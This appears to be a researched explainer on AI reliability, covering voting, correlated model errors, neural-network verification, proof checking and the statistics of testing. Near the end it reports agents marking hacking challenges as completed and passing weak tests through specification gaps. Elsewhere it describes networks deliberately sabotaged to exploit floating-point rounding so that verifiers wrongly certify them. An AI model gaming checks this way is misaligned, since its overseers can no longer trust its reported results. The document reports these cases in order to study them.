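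Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a later version on the same day gave 2%. The revision also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Both versions show a large improvement over the previous model, but the size of the same-day change shows that the rate depends heavily on how the company measures it. The rate is also not comparable with Artificial Analysis' rates.

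Questions with no right answer test abstention most directly. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them that they could answer "NA" for unknown ones. In 33.6% of the responses, the model classified the invented species anyway. By model, the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The rate for the much larger GPT-5 was 2.5%, so a model need not be large to decline such questions. This test can show that a model guesses too much but not that it abstains too much, because a program that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score.

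## Do repeated runs, voting and second opinions remove the errors?

Voting over repeated runs can remove most of the errors that vary from run to run, but it leaves the errors a model makes every time. Asking a different model removes only some of those, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Making a model give the same output every time doesn't make it right more often.

### Identical output

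A language model's answers to the same question vary somewhat even at "temperature 0", the setting at which the software always takes the most probable word.

The variation starts with rounding, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20.

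The order changes because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives this explanation and rejects the common one, that the parallel units of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. When the AI company repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

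The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on the earlier ones. The lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and in the end there were 80 different answers. Both birthplaces are correct, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

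Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten operations took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where making one of 11 requests deterministic cut the total output by 56%. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since achieved identical output in *Detent* with only 4% to 17% more time per token than standard software.

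They also tested how this affects accuracy by giving a Qwen3 model 1,319 school arithmetic problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the text of the answer changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final result changed on only 33. Accuracy was about the same with standard software (93.7% to 94.0%) as with two deterministic systems (93.5% to 94.2%). The figures imply that the model got the same wrong result at all three loads on at least 50 problems, so most of the errors did not depend on the load.

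If the inputs repeat exactly, identical output in effect turns Agent B from the first section into Agent A. The agent will repeat its first answer, whether it was right or wrong. This helps with finding bugs, and it lets an auditor with the same hardware and software rerun a request and check the output. An airline's agent would also treat five identical refund requests alike, but it might wrongly refuse all five.

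Customers rarely use identical words, and a deterministic model can still change its answer when the wording changes. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a model 50 factual questions in ten different wordings each, always taking the most probable word. On average, the most common answer to a question made up only 44% of the responses. This is weak evidence about leading models, because the model was very small (600 million weights) and both researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in the compression method they were testing. The Princeton study is better evidence because it tested leading models and found that rewording hurt several of them.

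Flouro and Chadwick also give an example of a model that became more consistent after compression but was still wrong. When asked to name the largest planet in ten different wordings, the original model never gave the same answer more than twice. The compressed version answered "the sun" six times.

### Majority votes

Voting takes the opposite approach and makes use of the variation. An odd number n of runs answer the same question, and the software returns the answer that most of them give. If the runs are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

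P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over every j greater than n/2.

If three runs are each correct with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting removes almost three quarters of the errors.

This result depends on the errors being random. Suppose instead that half of the failures fall on tasks the model always gets wrong. The model then fails every time on 5% of tasks and succeeds on the other 95% with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. Its accuracy on a single run is still 90%, but votes now help much less:

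| Number of runs | All errors random (Agent B) | Half of the errors fixed | All errors fixed (Agent A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 11 | 99.97% | just under 95% | 90% |

No number of votes can raise the middle column above 95%, because every vote is wrong on the remaining tasks. The juggling-ball errors in the first section are of this kind, since they remained after a majority vote over many runs.

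Voting can even lower accuracy. If a task has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time, and more votes lower that further. When there are many possible answers, voting can help even if the model is wrong more often than right, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

On ShellBench, which tests everyday agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least two of three attempts on an estimated 63.6% of tasks. A majority vote would therefore gain only about one percentage point over a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, the vote would succeed on 68.4% of tasks. For the average model, a vote would lower the success rate slightly, from 44.4% to 43.8%. Software would also need a way to recognise that two long written answers agree.

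### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked far better on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting system called MAKER that got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage.

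Each call to the model produced only one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position. Software discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and kept calling the model until one reply was k votes ahead of every other.

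If there is only one competing wrong reply, and errors are independent, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. The table assumes that one reply in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly what the researchers found for replies of normal length.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of completing all the steps |
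|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes. Small errors compound over a long task, but the lead needed to offset them grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the formula for this lead, a model that was wrong one time in ten would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of finishing.

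The task had to be split up because a vote needs matching replies, and two attempts at thousands of moves would rarely match from beginning to end. The puzzle is unusually easy to split, because the current position and the previous move contain everything the model needs for the next move. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had exactly one right reply, which let software compare replies character by character. Because the researchers knew the right replies, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before starting.

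Above all, the errors were nearly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. The full task contained a few harder steps, one of which needed 18 votes. In the two published examples of wrong replies to that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 for the top one instead of disk 2. Both replies proposed the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so their votes went to different answers. If the positions had matched, both votes would have counted for the same wrong answer.

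For such cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes. This could turn sensitivity to wording into an advantage, since an error that depends on one phrasing would no longer affect every vote. Rewording wouldn't help with an error that depends on the content, such as a miscalculated fraction.

The group acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, so MAKER's achievement is correcting a language model's errors over a very long task. It is unclear whether people can split less tidy work in the same way. In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER that broke up problems by itself multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached its target of 95% on six-digit numbers, but multiplication also has a single right answer. Many office tasks have no single right answer, and an agent can vote on a decision only before acting on it.

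### Different models, same mistakes

If one model always gets a question wrong, another might get it right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
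| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after adjusting for those factors. This makes voting less useful, because the most accurate models, which developers would most like to combine, are the least independent.

The comparison with random choice overstates how much of the agreement on errors comes from the models themselves. Question writers make some wrong options tempting on purpose, and people choose them too. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as agreeing on an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. But for a developer who wants to combine models, it matters little whether the shared mistakes come from similar training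 or from tempting questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. In the most extreme case, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six other questions 36 of them chose the same wrong option. Voting on these seven questions would have made the wrong answer look certain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models on a benchmark of legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting did worse than the best model partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. Weighting the votes could at least match the best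 model, but only if the developer had enough questions with known answers to identify it.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers also hoped that voting would remove errors from programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting system picks the majority output. If failures are independent and rare, the majority should almost never be wrong.

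Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

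Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, sometimes as many as eight at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might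 have prevented some of them.

Voting still cut failures by about a factor of three. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But the expected number of joint failures implies that if the programs had been independent, a group of three would have failed on an average of about 0.3 inputs in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group failure rate by a factor of about 400.

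Disagreement between outputs can also warn of an error. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways used a similar pair of programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. This form of abstention needs a safe fallback, and it fails when both programs make the same mistake.

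### Checking and self-correction

A second model can also check the first one's work for mistakes, but its usefulness depends on which mistakes it catches. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on refactorings, which are changes to a program's code that should leave its behaviour the same. At temperature 0, the model judged 88.5% of all cases correctly. It recognised 95.1% of the changes that stopped the program from compiling, but only 58.5% of those that altered its behaviour. Of about 41 changes that altered behaviour, it passed 15 as harmless.

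A compiler finds the first kind of error without a language model, so the checker was weakest where developers needed it most. It was more accurate with its default, partly random setting than with randomness switched off.

Checkers also make some of the same mistakes as the models they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models lost points when they were right and the key was wrong. Checking the reasoning behind an answer might work better than simply comparing answers.

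Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates. When a model errs on 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of errors on average, the combined failure rate is 1% only if the model's errors are no harder to spot than average. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer. Let a be its accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and s the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

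a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose a general instruction to reconsider leads a model to correct 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. A model with 60% accuracy would improve to 69%, but one with 90% accuracy would drop to 88.5%, because it has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. The more accurate a model already is, the better it must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for the instruction to help.

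In MAKER, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, about a hundred times as often as shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misapplied the rules early on, noticed a contradiction, and kept reconsidering the same position until it ran out of space. The length may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. Either way, discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

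Reviews are more likely to catch errors when they bring in new information. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a chain of agents passing along the same evidence can do no better than one ideal decision-maker who has all of it. Real models are not ideal, so a second look can find something the first one missed, particularly where checking an answer is easier than finding it, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. But an agent that runs its code and reads the error message learns something it could not have learned by rereading the code.

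Voting among repeated runs of one model therefore removes mainly its random errors, and using other models removes some of its systematic errors. Mistakes that the models share can pass every vote and every review, however many copies are used. Catching them requires evidence from outside the models, such as a test result, a reliable document, a person's judgement or, where someone can state the requirement precisely enough, a mathematical proof.

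## Can a network or its output be proved correct?

Engineers can prove some properties of some networks, for example that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter its label. They cannot prove that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write that requirement down as a formula. For some tasks it is easier to check each output than to prove that the network is correct. With such checks, AI models that often make mistakes could produce reliable proofs of famous conjectures in 2026.

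### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

A test covers one input at a time. A verifier, which is a program that proves properties of networks, covers a whole range of inputs at once. The simplest verifiers use interval analysis. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 0.3 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. For these inputs, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit outputs at most 0.2. The second unit also outputs at most 0.2, so the sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 0.2, because whenever one unit's output is positive, the other's is 0. Interval analysis gives the looser bound because it bounds each unit separately, as though the two could have different inputs.

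We can tighten the bound by splitting the range at 0.5. One unit always outputs 0 in the lower half and the other always outputs 0 in the upper half, so the sum is at most 0.2 in both. Alternatively, we can keep x in the calculation. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

(2x − 1 + 0.2)/2 + (1 − 2x + 0.2)/2 = 0.2

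because x cancels out. The most successful verifiers combine splitting with straight-line bounds, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. A verifier could settle any question about a ReLU network by checking every on-off pattern, but n units have up to 2^n patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

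One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows where the difficulty comes from. Its designer turned logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the network's output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. A second output rules out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 1 could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

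Practical problems are often much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so it could have up to 2^300 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Their program could ignore many of the units, and it proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Some early proof attempts took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. In 47 cases the property was false.

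### What verifiers can handle

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. These claims concerned changes to particular photographs, ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. VGG-16 was also the largest network the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A language model with 35 billion weights is about 250 times the size of VGG-16.

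A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than VGG-16. The competition's two image transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN could prove just 123 of 200 claims about them, after the designers had removed the easiest cases. No verifier proved any of the 45 claims about three networks that recognise traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN disproved 36 of them.

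Networks that are easy to verify are less accurate. Developers train them to keep the bounds tight, which restricts what they can learn. The table shows some of the best such networks, each tested on 10,000 images. TinyImageNet has 200 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. An image counts as proved if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier shows that no alteration within the limit can change the classification.

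| Images and limit on alterations | Network | Right on unaltered images | Proved | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At the 8/255 limit, the best adversarially trained network classifies about 94% of unaltered images correctly and withstands known attacks on 74%. The network with the proved score of 35.5% is more than 36 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, but a better attack cannot lower its proved score, whereas it could lower the 74%. A faster verifier would hardly raise the proved score, since the undecided images could add at most 1.3 points. A faster verifier might help more at 2/255, because the wide network has the lower proved score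 there but also more than twice as many undecided images.

### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it ignores what happens inside them. Software adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. This is a majority vote like those in the previous section, except that every run sees a slightly different input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the vote cannot change if an attacker alters the image by less than

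R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because altering the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap enough that the vote cannot change much. With two classes, a shift of length d can lower the probability of the winning answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) at worst. In the example, a shift of 1 leaves it at 63% or more, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%.

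The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 can take one value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a full-size ImageNet photograph shifts each by less than 1/255.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% sure that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.23, but it takes 1,000 runs for one image. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a network with σ = 0.25 got 67% of unaltered images right, and 49% provably right within a radius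 of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got only 44% of unaltered images right, and 12% provably right within a radius of 3.

For a new image, the radius guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within it, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Exact arithmetic and rounding

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but a network in use rounds its results. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0. In 64-bit double precision, the same calculation gives 1.

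Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find cases where two verifiers' guarantees were false. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier that is right about a network computed in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the version people run.

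Researchers added units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The units compute sums such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose result depends on the number format or the order of the additions, and they are connected so that one result makes the network misclassify almost every image. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another, running on a graphics chip, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten. This second version deliberately exploits the batch effect that makes language models' answers vary.

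All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected the version that depended on batch size. None detected the version that depended on the number format or the hardest of the versions that depended on the order of additions, although the latter did not misbehave in any setting the group tried.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding would probably matter only for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. The attacks are most worrying for a buyer who relies on a proof because they don't trust the supplier. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier would need exact details of how the deployed software computes, including the order of operations. Software that always adds in the same order, such as Thinking Machines Lab's, would make this easier. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, is another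 option.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so answering was worthwhile only if a verifier was more than about 94% likely to be right. Even so, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94.

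### Requirements without a formula

Collision avoidance suits verification because its inputs are physical quantities, such as speed and direction, and engineers can state what the system should do for them. A pedestrian detector is harder to verify because its input is an array of brightness values. Proving it correct would require a formula that picks out exactly the arrays showing a pedestrian, and that formula would itself be a perfect detector.

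Researchers therefore prove more limited properties instead of correctness. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object in a given photograph after small changes to the pixels. The verification program α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 66 of 72 cases, but a proof for one photograph does not cover others the detector will see.

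Another set replaces real photographs with artificial ones. A generator network receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can therefore write down the requirement that the estimate be close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 such claims and disproved 12. But these proofs cover only the pictures the generator can draw, and a real road may look different.

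### Checking the output

In mathematics, people can state what they want in a formal language. One such language is Lean, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a Lean version of the proof existed a day after the models found it. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly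 a century of agent time. Most of that work may have led nowhere, but OpenAI needed only one complete proof that passed the computer check.

In effect, a reliable checker turns pass@k into reliability. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one success, and the checker finds it. But the checker must be very good. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability q, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

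p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

A less reliable generator needs a stricter checker. When a generator is right once in 1,000 attempts, a checker that accepts every right attempt and 1% of wrong ones will accept mostly wrong attempts, with only about 9% of those accepted being right. If it instead accepts one wrong attempt in a million, 99.9% of those accepted are right.

This approach needs a formal specification, and none exists for a diagnosis from an X-ray. Each check must take little compute, because a system that fails 999 times for every success must check 1,000 attempts. Failed attempts must also do no harm. That is true of a bad proof, which an agent can discard, but it may not be true of a mistaken refund or email, which is hard to take back.

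Software development often meets these conditions in part. Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, came second in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and nobody refuted any of its answers. Earlier competitions provided many problems to test it on, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network.

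### Specifications that miss what people wanted

A checker can enforce only what the specification contains. If someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

Tests leave larger gaps than a formal specification because they cover only some inputs. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing a test of 200 random inputs. Tests also cannot resolve ambiguity about what a sentence in the specification was supposed to mean.

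An agent that keeps trying until something passes is likely to find such gaps, because a wrong solution that passes may be easier to reach than a right one. The agent may also interfere with the check itself, as the agents in AI Village did when they marked hacking challenges as completed.

The verification competition penalises a "true" answer only if somebody produces a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported that all 200 claims about the image transformers were true, while the overall winner could prove only 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT may be right. But the designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, and a program that answered "true" every time would also have received full marks on these claims. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is some reason to doubt its answers here. The organisers' long-term goal is to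 require a checkable proof for every "true" answer.

Even in mathematics, people have to read the statement of a theorem as well as trust its proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerned a fluid under a smooth outside force. The version with no outside force is a different theorem, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with heavy use of AI. A correct proof can also leave people without the understanding they wanted, and no proof checker tests for understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

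### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from single networks and outputs to what an AI system does in the world. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems of similar importance should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before using it.

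The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Researchers can already do this for very small systems. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, each problem combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a safety condition, and the verifier must determine whether the condition holds in every state within given limits. The machines have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 weights. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six claims and disproving the other six. Two verifiers settled all 80 problems in another set, which concerns the stability of a controller for a simple drone.

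The drone also illustrates the main objection to the proposal, that a proof covers only the model of the world. Here that model is a small neural network that approximates how the drone moves. If the real drone moves differently, as it might in a strong wind, the proof no longer applies. Szász and colleagues found such a mismatch even between a network and the computer it runs on, which should be far easier to model than weather or people.

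Supporters can reply that all safety engineering depends on models. Engineers who certify a reactor estimate the probability of each failure from a simplified description and allow a margin for what it leaves out. The computability theorems do not rule out guarantees with such margins. For example, a world model could include every wind up to a certain speed, and the system could hand over control when a sensor measures a stronger wind.

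AI's progress in mathematics helps with only part of this programme. If AI models can write long formal proofs, and tools as good as vibecheck take two months to build, proving will take much less work. People still have to write or check the world model and the specification, and a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in either. Engineers can compare the world model for a drone in a test hall with measurements. A world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to predict what they do with its advice, and nobody knows how to write one.

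## Can testing and engineering make the whole system dependable?

Engineers can make a whole system dependable even if its neural network is not, provided they limit where the system operates and how much harm it can do. Testing supplies part of the evidence, but no practical test can show that failures are as rare as aviation requires. Waymo's driverless taxis illustrate both points. They have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, but California banned them from its freeways in November 2026.

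### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers usually take the value of p at which that chance drops to 5% as an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

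Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent handles 3,000 refund requests without a mistake, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in 1,000 requests. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 4.7 in 3,000, or once in 630 requests.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing through testing that an aircraft meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many hours.

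Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found no shortcut for measuring the reliability of such software. Statistical models that extrapolate from the falling number of bugs during development also need far too much testing. Redundant programs would help if they failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs written by students had shown that we can't assume they do.

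Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using a different kind of probability argument. If an engineer considers every failure rate equally likely before a test, then after t hours without a failure, the engineer should give the program a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Justifying better odds requires other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could improve the odds enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

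Regulators therefore expect developers of the most critical flight software to trace the code to written requirements and to review and test it against them, instead of demanding a billion-hour test. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, so they depend more on testing, which has the same limits for networks as for other software.

For cars, the targets are less extreme but still demanding. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into service.

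These figures hold only if the trials resemble actual use. If the 3,000 test requests were all in tidy English, they are weak evidence about customers who write in fragments and make typos, and no evidence about attackers.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial used the same system, but developers keep changing AI products. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero with each new version. The old record still supports some confidence in a similar new model, though retraining can move failures to different inputs.

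How much this matters depends on how hard the tests are to repeat. A developer can rerun 3,000 recorded refund requests on a new model in an afternoon. But if the developer then adjusts the model until it passes, the requests are no longer a random sample, and the next clean result proves much less.

A car company can repeat its past miles with new software only in a simulator, which also needs testing. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a new software release would need to drive 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it has a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they might cover that distance in a few weeks, but the release would already be on the road.

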